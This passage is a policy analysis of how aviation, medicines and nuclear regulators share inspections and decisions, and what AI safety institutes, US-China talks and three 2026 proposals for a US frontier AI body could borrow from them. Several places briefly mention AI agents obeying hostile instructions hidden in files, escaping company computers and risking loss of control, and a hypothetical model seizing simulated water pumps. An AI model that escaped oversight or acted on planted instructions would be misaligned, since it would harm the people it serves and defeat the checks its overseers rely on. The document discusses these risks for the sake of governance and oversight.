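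Countries also share accident investigations. Under ICAO's rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it can take part. Other regulators receive the findings and can see whether the authority that approved the design made a mistake. But accident investigation has the lowest average score in ICAO's audits, at 56%, and only 44% of states have an independent investigating body. AI institutes have nothing comparable. Even where developers report incidents to one authority, no agreement gives a foreign institute the right to join the investigation.

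The institutes also have little experience of working together. American and European aviation engineers have worked on the same aircraft for decades, so they know where their judgements differ. The Network has held only three joint exercises, but its members could hold more without new laws.

Aviation authorities also face consequences when their oversight is weak. Mexican airlines lost business because of poor oversight in Mexico, so people with influence wanted it fixed. No outside body audits AI institutes, and a weak one loses only its reputation. Developers are currently best placed to punish an institute, because they can withdraw access to their models, and they are more likely to do this to a demanding institute than to a careless one.

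Finally, an aviation authority can keep an aircraft out of its market until the manufacturer supplies the evidence it wants. The EU's AI Office is the only body in the Network with a comparable power. AISI could not do what EASA did with the 737 MAX unless the developer agreed.

The audit is the easiest part of the aviation system to copy. The Network could write a short list of questions for its members and publish their answers. It might ask whether an institute has run a frontier model itself, whether it can publish a finding without the developer's consent, and how quickly it warns its partners about a serious weakness. Members could also declare where their methods depart from the Network's guidance, as states do under Article 38. ICAO's experience suggests that auditors should ask for evidence of recent tests and warnings as well as written policies, and repeat the audit every few years.

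## Medicines: accepting another country's inspections

Medicines regulators accept less from one another than aviation authorities do. The United States and the European Union rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but each decides for itself which medicines to allow on the market. Even this limited arrangement took 25 years to negotiate and put in place.

The inspections check whether a factory follows "good manufacturing practice", rules on raw materials, procedures, record-keeping and laboratory testing meant to ensure that every batch has the right strength and purity. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, and their European counterparts used to visit some of the same factories in the same year, even ones with strong records, according to *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (FDA,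 2023).

### A first attempt without a method

Negotiations between the United States and the EU began in April 1994 and stalled over inspection reports, BioWorld reported. The two sides reached an agreement in 1998, as part of a trade deal that also covered telephone equipment and pleasure boats. The FDA then had three years from December 1998 to judge whether the inspection systems of the EU's 15 member states were equivalent to its own.

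An FDA deputy commissioner told Congress that the agency would finish equivalency determinations for only two or three EU countries in three years, according to The Tan Sheet's *FDA Expects To Finish Several EU GMP Equivalency Determinations in 3 Years*. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Mutual Recognition Agreement* (August 1999) that the FDA planned to spend about $10 million and 125 years of staff time by 2002 but hadn't decided how to apply the agreement's roughly 30 criteria. The report adds that the two sides had different definitions of good manufacturing practice and agreed to keep both.

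The EU and the US never fully implemented their 1998 agreement. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) names two main obstacles. The FDA had to black out trade secrets in the reports it sent to Europe, and it doubted whether every national authority in the EU was competent. This doubt grew when ten more countries joined the EU in 2004.

### What each side examined

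A 2012 US law helped with the first obstacle. It let the FDA share certain trade secrets with a foreign government without the company's consent, provided the FDA had certified that the government could protect them and the government had promised in writing to do so.

To deal with the second, the FDA began sending staff to Europe in 2014 to watch the EU audit its own national authorities. The EU already ran these audits to keep its members consistent, so the FDA could build on them. In early 2017 the two sides signed a revised agreement, published in *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017). The agreement contains one definition of good manufacturing practice and seven criteria for recognising an authority. The FDA assessed each European authority separately, using several kinds of evidence.

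| What the FDA wanted to know | What it examined |
|---|---|
| Does the authority have the legal power to inspect? | National legislation on manufacturing |
| Are its inspectors competent? | Four inspection reports and the training files of the inspectors responsible |
| Is it independent of the companies it inspects? | Conflict-of-interest policies and a questionnaire signed by a senior official |
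| Do its procedures work in practice? | An EU audit against 78 indicators, including a factory inspection, with FDA staff observing |
| Can it keep secrets? | The government's legal authority and demonstrated ability to protect them, and a written commitment |

The FDA had 70 days to decide once it had a complete, translated file. The EU examined the FDA in a similar way, with an audit and a comparison of the two sides' manufacturing rules, and finished by July 2017. Neither side required the other's procedures to be identical to its own.

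### From eight authorities to all of them

Under the revised agreement, recognition would start on 1 November 2017 if the FDA had assessed at least eight authorities. The agreement would end if the FDA hadn't assessed all 28 by 15 July 2019, provided the member states had sent their files on time.

On 31 October 2017 the FDA recognised the authorities of Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom (FDA, 2017). Four more countries followed in March 2018, Germany on 26 June 2019, and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline (European Medicines Agency, 2026). From 11 July, European importers no longer had to retest each batch of the American medicines covered, as long as the manufacturer had tested it in the United States and supplied a certificate.

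The all-or-nothing deadline helped smaller countries, because the FDA could not recognise only the main drug producers. It also gave the FDA a reason to be lenient with the last few countries. But the agreement allowed limited recognition, so the FDA could accept only some of an authority's inspections. An archived FDA web page, *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*, shows that in June 2023 the FDA's recognition of Malta excluded sterile medicines. For Slovakia, it covered only factories that made a single chemical ingredient for medicines taken by mouth.

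The agreement reduced duplication. *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (Abdoo, 2019), by an FDA official, reports that by December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading its partners' findings. European inspectors had carried out 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had carried out 14 for the EU. These figures don't show whether medicines became safer. A committee of the US National Academies, which the FDA had asked to study such agreements around the world, found a surprising lack of data on their successes and problems.

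Both sides have extended the arrangement slowly since then. Since October 2025, European authorities have been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other countries, such as India. The FDA finished assessing the EU's veterinary authorities in May 2026. Human vaccines were still outside the working agreement in June 2026, although the two sides were supposed to consider them by July 2022.

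### Shared findings, separate decisions

Under the agreement, accepting an inspection report means relying on its factual findings. Suppose a Spanish inspector finds that a factory has not cleaned its capsule-filling machines properly. The FDA can ask for the report and must receive it within 30 days. It may accept as fact that the machines were dirty, but it doesn't have to respond as Spain does. Spain might issue a statement of non-compliance, which bars the factory's products from the EU market. The FDA might send the company a warning letter, ask Spain to inspect again or send its own inspectors.

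The FDA can also reject a report that is inconsistent or conflicts with other evidence, but it must give reasons. Either side may suspend its recognition of an authority. These rights make the agreement less risky to join because both regulators keep the power to check.

The two sides exchange full inspection reports, which makes separate decisions easier because each side can judge whether the other's conclusions follow from its findings. The National Academies' *Regulating Medicines in a Globalized World* (2020) notes that similar agreements elsewhere rely mainly on certificates, which state only the conclusion.

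Regulators rely less on each other's inspections when those inspections are closer to the decision to approve a medicine. The FDA tailors each pre-approval inspection to a particular application, partly to check that the company's data are genuine. It wants to understand its partners' programmes thoroughly before relying on their pre-approval inspections. By 2021, work on including these inspections in the mutual recognition agreement was on hold, according to *Despite MRA*, a trade article about why the FDA still inspects so often in Europe.

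Countries still approve medicines separately, and the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows why this matters. Its American developer, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design. In one, patients on the high dose declined about 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other found no benefit. Both trials showed that the drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease.

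In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug, against the advice of its outside experts. It considered the removal of amyloid "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, which is enough for a faster form of approval that requires a further trial. That December, the EMA's expert committee recommended refusal. It agreed that the drug removed amyloid, but said that the link between this and clinical improvement was not established, that the trials' results conflicted, and that some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain. Biogen withdrew its European application in 2022.

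Regulators can also agree that a medicine works but disagree about whether the benefit is worth the risk. The FDA gave full approval to a related drug, lecanemab, in 2023. The EMA's committee rejected it in July 2024 because it thought the small benefit did not justify the risk of brain swelling and bleeding. Four months later the committee recommended approval, but only for patients whose genes put them at lower risk. Local conditions may matter too. The National Academies' report suggests that Australia, with its strong sun and high rates of skin cancer, might judge some skin medicines differently from a cooler country.

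Some governments accept foreign approvals. EU countries recognise one another's, but they share medicines laws and a court that can settle disputes. Mexico relieved shortages by unilaterally recognising approvals from regulators it trusted. A country that can't review every medicine itself may well be safer relying on a good foreign decision than making a poor one of its own. But it then also accepts the foreign regulator's view of how much risk is tolerable.

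### Common guidelines and the industry's role

Separate decisions would be much more expensive if each regulator required different trials. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) exists largely to prevent this. Regulators and industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan founded it in 1990, and other regulators, including those of China, Brazil and South Korea, joined later. It writes technical guidelines on testing medicines and documenting the results.

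One of them covers medicines for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. It recommends that companies test such a medicine on about 1,500 people before approval, with 300 to 600 of them taking it for six months and at least 100 for a year. Each regulator still decides how many side effects are too many. Another guideline sets standards for protecting people in clinical trials and keeping the data credible. The National Academies' report quotes its aim as "mutual acceptance of data" by regulators. ICH also has a common format for applications, so a company can send mostly the same file to the U.S. regulator and the EMA, though each makes its own decision.

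Experts from regulators and companies draft a guideline. Once the members have agreed on the technical content, the regulators alone approve the draft and consult the public in their own countries or regions. They then revise it with the industry's experts, but only regulators can adopt the final version. Each regulator puts it into effect under its own law.

Critics object that companies help to write the rules for their own products. The sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued in 2002 that ICH had lowered safety standards and presented this as scientific progress. For example, ICH decided early on to cut the longest general toxicity study in rodents from 12 months to six. ICH argued that past studies showed the extra months added little, so the change saved time and animals without hiding dangers. Its supporters also say that companies know the most about running trials and that regulators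 can refuse any text.

Regulators can veto a bad guideline, but the veto is less useful when a good proposal is never discussed, because companies can afford to send experts to every working group and patient groups aren't members. The best protection is probably for regulators to employ enough scientists to propose and test alternatives themselves.

### What AI institutes could share first

The factory agreement is a better guide to what institutes in different countries could do together soon than proposals for an "FDA for AI", which usually call for a body that can approve or refuse a model. The institutes could accept one another's test data long before they accept one another's judgement that a model is safe.

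The institutes could not copy the agreement exactly. Its criteria require an authority to have the legal power to inspect and the means to act against a dangerous product. The EU's AI Office has comparable powers, but AISI would meet neither requirement. To share test data, the institutes could drop these two requirements and keep the observed inspection and the checks on staff, conflicts of interest and secrecy. A Japanese team, for instance, could watch AISI run a test and then compare the final report with what the team had seen. Recognition could also be partial, as it was for Slovakia. It could cover an institute's cybersecurity tests but not its biological ones.

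Institutes would need to address confidentiality early. The FDA could not share full inspection reports until the law was changed, and institutes that test under voluntary agreements would need developers' consent to share results with partners. They could write this consent into the agreements before testing starts, so that a developer could not object after an unfavorable finding.

Twenty-five years is too long for frontier AI, but much of the delay came before the two sides had a workable method. After the revised agreement took effect, the FDA finished assessing the remaining 20 authorities in less than two years. The two sides also recognised inspectorates rather than individual factories, so one assessment could cover many later inspections. Similarly, an AI safety institute that had earned recognition would not have to earn it again for every new model.

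Governments would still disagree about what the data meant. Like the amyloid results for aducanumab, a model's score on AISI's simulated company network may or may not predict what happens outside the test. Two governments that accepted the same score could therefore disagree about the threat to real hospitals, or agree about the threat but disagree about whether the model's benefits outweighed it.

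## Nuclear inspection, China and trust between rivals

Nuclear regulation had to work among governments that were preparing for war with each other, whereas aviation and medicines regulators mostly learned to rely on one another while their governments were on good terms. When President Eisenhower proposed an international nuclear agency to the United Nations in December 1953, he warned that "the fearful engines of atomic might are not ours alone", according to The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957, with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members.

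The IAEA has two separate tasks. Its safety work aims to prevent accidents and consists mostly of advice, since a reactor accident hurts the country that has it and every government already wants to prevent one. Its nuclear safeguards are inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. These are compulsory for most countries because a secret weapons programme benefits the country that runs it, so other countries won't take that government's word.

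### Advice on safety

The IAEA's safety standards range from short statements of principle to detailed guides. They bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists. Otherwise, each country decides whether to write them into law.

The main treaty on the subject, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, came into force in 1996. It requires members to have nuclear safety laws, to assess the safety of their power plants, and to separate the regulator from bodies that promote nuclear energy. It sets almost no numerical limits and has no penalties. Instead, every three years each member writes a report on how it meets these duties. The other members read the report and send written questions, then discuss the answers in closed meetings in Vienna. Countries can also invite teams of foreign experts to examine a plant or a regulator.

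Bulgaria shows that this can work. In 1991 an IAEA team visited four old Soviet-designed reactors at Kozloduy and found them in such poor condition that it advised against running them without repairs. Bulgaria shut down two for repairs, and foreign operators and the European Community provided expertise and money. However, Bulgaria badly wanted that help and later wanted to join the EU, which made it much more likely to act on criticism.

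Japan did not have the same incentive. An IAEA team reviewed its nuclear regulator in 2007. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, but the team considered it independent in practice and suggested only that the law should make this clearer. Japan left the arrangement as it was. The following year, the power company TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was protected against waves of about 6 metres. TEPCO did not build higher defences, and it gave the regulator the figure only days before the tsunami of March 2011 flooded the plant and three reactors melted down. A commission of Japan's parliament later blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and TEPCO. The IAEA team had reviewed the regulator's structure and rules but had not checked whether it could stand up to a powerful company.

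The convention stayed weak even after that. Switzerland proposed an amendment to make members upgrade older plants, but the United States, Russia and others opposed it. In 2015 members settled for a declaration with no legal force.

### Why operators criticise each other in private

Nuclear operators also run their own peer reviews, which are often blunter than those between governments. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Ten years later, after the Chernobyl disaster, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They had a strong common interest, because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them.

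INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to observe a plant for a couple of weeks. They grade it and present the result privately to the company's chief executive. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a closed annual meeting, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. A company with a bad grade therefore pays more for insurance and loses standing among its peers.

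This depends on confidentiality. A shift supervisor who admits that the crew ignored an alarm is helping the reviewers, but the same admission could lead to a lawsuit or a newspaper story. If that happened often, supervisors would stop admitting mistakes. INPO gave some of its incident reports to the American nuclear regulator on condition that they stay secret, and a campaign group sued to see them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them, because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not normally publish such material.

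The drawback is that people who live near a badly run plant can't see its grade. This is less serious in the United States because the regulator has its own inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to shut down. It shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO told the company's directors that senior management was at fault, and the chief executive soon left. AI developers might be equally frank with one another in private, but in most countries no regulator could step in if that failed.

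### Counting nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors compare the declaration with the plant's records, then weigh and measure samples. Suppose a store held 100 kilograms of plutonium at the last inspection. It has since received 40 and shipped 35, so it should hold 105. If inspectors find only 97, 8 kilograms are missing, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

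Measurement alone is not enough at the largest plants. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and install cameras. If a seal is intact, they don't have to measure the contents again. If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

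In 1992, inspectors caught North Korea lying about its plutonium. The country said it had separated about 90 grams in a single batch. Inspectors took samples from its equipment and waste, and because radioactive elements decay at known rates, the samples showed that it had separated plutonium more than once. The inspectors asked to see two more sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The inspectors had done their job by detecting the lie, but other governments failed to stop the programme.

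In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported no diversion, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at the same complex they visited. In practice they could check only what Iraq had declared. The programme was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded with a further agreement in 1997, under which countries declare more, admit inspectors to other buildings at short notice and let them test for traces of undeclared work. It applies only to countries that accept it. A country can also suspend cooperation, as Iran did in July 2025 after Israel and the United States bombed sites that the IAEA inspected.

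The compulsory inspections do not cover the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. These five admit inspectors voluntarily, to civilian sites they choose. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's weapons under separate treaties, such as the 1987 agreement that let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy its medium-range missiles. An AI inspection system copied from the IAEA's safeguards would therefore do little to check the two countries that build most frontier models, unless they accepted more inspection than they have for nuclear material.

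### China's counterpart to the institutes

China does not belong to the Network. Its representatives attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the statement that led to the Network, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* That July, two prominent Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly argued that China should set up its own institute and take part.

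The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared shortly before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* reported that an official list of summit events labelled it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". CnAISDA's stated role is to represent China in work with similar bodies abroad.

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations, most of which *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had already identified as doing similar work to the British and American institutes. Two of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, evaluate AI systems. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* explains that a coalition saved the government from choosing between rival institutions, and that the new body had no dedicated staff or budget of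 its own. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, see its creation as pivotal but expect it to face substantial challenges at home as well as geopolitical tension. A foreign institute that wanted to run a joint test would probably have to arrange it with a member organisation.

China is more active on standards. It takes part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI and writes many standards of its own. One of these, issued in 2024 for generative AI services, sets a performance threshold. A provider must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer, so that a provider can't pass by blocking everything. Many of the forbidden topics are political, such as subverting the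 state, although others concern discrimination and privacy. A foreign government could understand what a pass means, but couldn't tell from it whether the model can break into a company's network.

Other Chinese documents are closer to the institutes' concerns. A government-backed framework published in September 2025 covers loss of human control over AI and its misuse to make weapons. The two countries therefore share some worries, even though they disagree about which political speech is dangerous.

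### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the current dialogue grew out of their trade negotiations. According to China's commerce ministry, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led its first session in September 2026 (state broadcaster 央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their summit in Washington to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

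The two governments describe this agreement in slightly different words and have not yet agreed on a name for the technology. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry calls the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue" and said it "respects the US side's wording". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* did not take this as confirmation that Xi had agreed to the term.

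InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not give a starting date for the US-China channel on AI incidents, define which incidents would justify using it or explain what information each side would share. An existing nuclear treaty is more specific. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl for two days, until a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Within months, governments on both sides of the Cold War signed a convention on early notification. It obliges a country to tell its neighbours about an accident that could spread significant radiation to them, and lists what they need to know, such as the time, the place and the likely release.

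*US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article by the American state-funded broadcaster VOA, reports several experts' views on what such a channel would require. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for telling each other, and technical staff to run the channel. He thought an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

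The United States does not yet have the first of these. Its October 2026 practices ask companies to report control incidents voluntarily, and their definition of an incident excludes cases where an agent obeys a hostile instruction hidden in a file. If a Chinese agent did that in an American hospital, China might use the same definition and conclude that it had nothing to report.

Chinese commentary suggests that Beijing wants firm rules. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to the state broadcaster, listed three likely subjects for the November talks: how to classify and grade AI risks, how to bring more countries into the conversation, and how to report incidents. The last would include which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one. Bessent described the American aims in looser terms on 10 November. He expected the two sides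 to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published an account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

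The dialogue was due to meet on 27 November, according to a single report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. There is no clear public evidence that it did. The leaders' talks on 19 November might count as the promised exchange, but they were a different kind of meeting from one where officials compare test methods.

The two governments had good reason to start small, because they were at odds over access to advanced technology only four days before Bessent described the military promise. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to AI chips. The same day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

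### Three groups that could write the standards

The question of whether China should help write common standards predates the dialogue. In September 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compared three groups that could write them. The first consists of the 11 signatories of a declaration at the Seoul summit, all allies or partners of the United States. The second adds China to the first, or might include only the American and Chinese bodies. The third is the existing ISO and IEC committee on AI, which then had 39 participating members and 26 observers.

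Fort scored each group on three qualities. Responsiveness means writing and revising standards fast enough to keep up with AI. Legitimacy means that a broad range of people and all the relevant countries accept the process. Expertise means having the technical knowledge to write requirements that testers can use.

| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
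|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, with or without the others | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Wider forum (ISO and IEC) | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

The scores are one author's judgement, but the reasons are clear enough to test. Fort expected a small group of similar countries to agree quickly. The Network is close to such a group, although it includes Kenya and leaves out Germany and Italy. It took 20 months from its first meeting to finish its guidance on benchmarks and has not agreed on any safety threshold, so the "high" score for responsiveness now looks too generous. The score for expertise fits AISI much better than it fits members that have never run a frontier model. Fort also assumed that these countries would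 stay close partners. The White House's request to withhold models from Britain suggests that even allies can stop sharing when one of them controls access.

The second group has come closest to the example Fort chose for it. Fort considered incident response a suitable subject because it could build trust, and Trump and Xi agreed to create an incident channel. But Fort expected the institutes to negotiate, possibly in time for the Paris summit. The current talks began a year and a half after that summit, led by a finance minister and a vice-premier. The score for expertise remains untested until technical staff from both sides work together. The "medium" score for responsiveness is about right if the channel opens soon, and too high if it doesn't.

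Fort gave the wider forum a low score for responsiveness partly because ISO and IEC normally revise standards only every five years. Its members also represent national standards bodies, which know less about frontier AI than the institutes do. Both problems remain. Fort suggested that institutes could advise their national delegates, or write a standard together and submit it to the committee. The Network could still submit its guidance this way. China could then comment and vote on a text it had no part in drafting, which might be enough for some subjects.

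Another risk is that each side builds its own wider forum. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. If those countries adopted Chinese test methods while the Network's members used their own, both groups could claim wide support but be unable to compare results with each other.

Australia belongs to the Network, but in November 2026 it also agreed with China to set up a dialogue between the two countries on AI safety, governance and uses, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*.

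### Whether to include China

The best reason to include China is that its models are used far beyond its borders. Many are free to download, so a company in Nairobi or Manchester can run one without permission. Chinese developers may never follow standards they had no part in writing. If the Network criticised a Chinese model, China could also easily dismiss the criticism by pointing out that its rivals wrote the test.

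Some test methods, however, would be useful to an attacker. A set of questions about biological weapons shows which steps experts think are hardest. Good elicitation can make a model better at hacking, and a record of how testers defeated a company's safeguards could help someone else defeat them. American officials, who restrict China's access to chips, are unlikely to hand over any of this. Adding China would also slow an already slow group. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel, VOA reported, that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support.

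These risks depend largely on what the two sides share. AISI has already published the number of attempts and the token limits from its test of Mythos Preview, so giving these facts to Chinese testers would reveal nothing new. Nuclear operators in WANO similarly discussed how to run a power station safely without discussing how to build a bomb. China could therefore help to define what counts as an incident and agree on what a test report should contain, while the most dangerous test questions stayed with one or a few institutes. The boundary would be harder to draw than it is for nuclear power, because the skills that reveal a model's weaknesses can also make it more capable.

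Excluding China does less harm where foreigners can test Chinese models themselves. The American centre published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing China's permission. Exclusion does much more harm when an agent escapes from a company's computers, since only the company and perhaps its government know what happened. The argument for including China is therefore strongest in incident reporting.

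### What a rival could check today

A government can already check a lot about a model that is free to download. Its experts can run their own tests, and they can confirm that another country tested the same version by comparing a short code calculated from the model's files. With a closed model, they can test only what the company offers to customers. The company could change that model the next day, and the experts would have no sure way to tell whether it was the version the company's own government had approved. They would learn nothing directly about a stronger model that the company used only internally.

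Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, as they can a nuclear plant, but not what its chips are computing or for whom. Companies can rent computing power in another country, which is why the American restrictions of November also covered overseas data centres. Researchers have proposed chips that would keep a secure record of their computations, so that inspectors could check a developer's account of how it trained a model. No two governments use such a system to check each other. Governments that wanted to would first have to agree on who makes the chips and who may read the records.

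Material accounting has no good equivalent for AI models either. Removing 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves a measurable shortfall, but copying a model leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector who finds it in place learns nothing about copies. Even if a government showed a rival that it had deleted a dangerous model from one data centre, the rival would not know whether copies remained in others.

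The promise about military AI would be harder still to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if each side let the other inspect its command systems, which neither is likely to do, the records could show that an officer had approved an attack but not whether the officer had understood the machine's recommendation.

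## Proposals for a United States frontier AI body

An agreement to share test results, whether with Britain or with China, needs an American body that can test frontier models and vouch for its findings. In 2026 the US centre had a small budget, no duties set by law and, from June, orders not to publish. That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, each proposed something stronger. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June, Anthropic a framework on 10 June and Hassabis an essay on 14 July.

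These companies would have to obey whatever Congress adopted, so each plan is partly lobbying. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three plans would have the United States set the terms for a body with international reach, and would limit the rules to the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The plans differ on who should test the models and whether anyone should be able to stop a release.

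### The three designs

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes building on the existing centre, then called CAISI. Congress would make CAISI permanent, fund it and place its director directly under a cabinet member. Other agencies would lend it weapons experts and secret data. Once CAISI had enough skill and capacity, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would test the models and recommend safeguards, but would not "approve or block deployments". Developers would also hire an outside auditor every year. Firms certified by CAISI would periodically examine both the models that companies use only internally and progress towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

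Anthropic (2026) starts with developers' duties. Its framework covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations (the EU's threshold) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results and a wider risk report every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, each would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish any disagreement.

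People compare Anthropic's plan to aviation regulation mainly because of an essay that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published alongside it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wrote that the government should have the legal power to block or deter dangerous releases. The plan itself is more cautious. It lists ways of blocking or deterring unsafe models as "possible approaches" and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter one. An aviation authority approves a design before any airline flies it, whereas the agency Anthropic proposes would act after finding a violation.

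Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a new standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need expensive engineers and a lot of computing power. The body would set the benchmark scores that make a model "Frontier-class" and would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

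Hassabis wanted the body to start work "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. His proposed 30-day period matches the one in President Trump's June executive order. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order's 30-day period probably reflects bargaining more than the time a thorough test takes.

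| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Congress funds the centre; developers hire their own auditors | Open; suggests government money or a common industry fund for evaluators | Mostly industry |
| Who tests | The US centre, plus assessors it certifies | The developer and an independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later | The new body, with federal agencies and the National Labs |
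| Access to models | Compulsory before release, once the centre is ready | Compulsory for the evaluator | Voluntary, later compulsory for release in the US |
| Power over release | None | Several options, including fines and bans | None at first; later, a model must pass |
| Deadline | Set by law; if the centre misses it, the developer may release | None for testing a particular model | Review starts up to 30 days before release |
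| Role for allies | The Network helps to build shared methods | None in testing; other countries may adapt the plan | No seats; a hope for shared international standards |

OpenAI's proposal defines the Network's role most clearly. The company expects the institutes to develop common ways of measuring risk and, over time, to help governments assess whether others are keeping to agreed safeguards. In September, OpenAI added a separate plan for international standards.

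The plans also differ on state laws such as California's. OpenAI wants Congress to override them where they cover the same risks. Anthropic would allow this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strictest measures in its own framework.

### One dangerous model, three outcomes

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 October and gives it to testers on 1 September. On 20 September they find that it took control of a simulated water company's pumps in 4 of 10 attempts, and that users can easily get round its safeguards. The developer thinks the simulation is unrealistic and wants to keep the release date.

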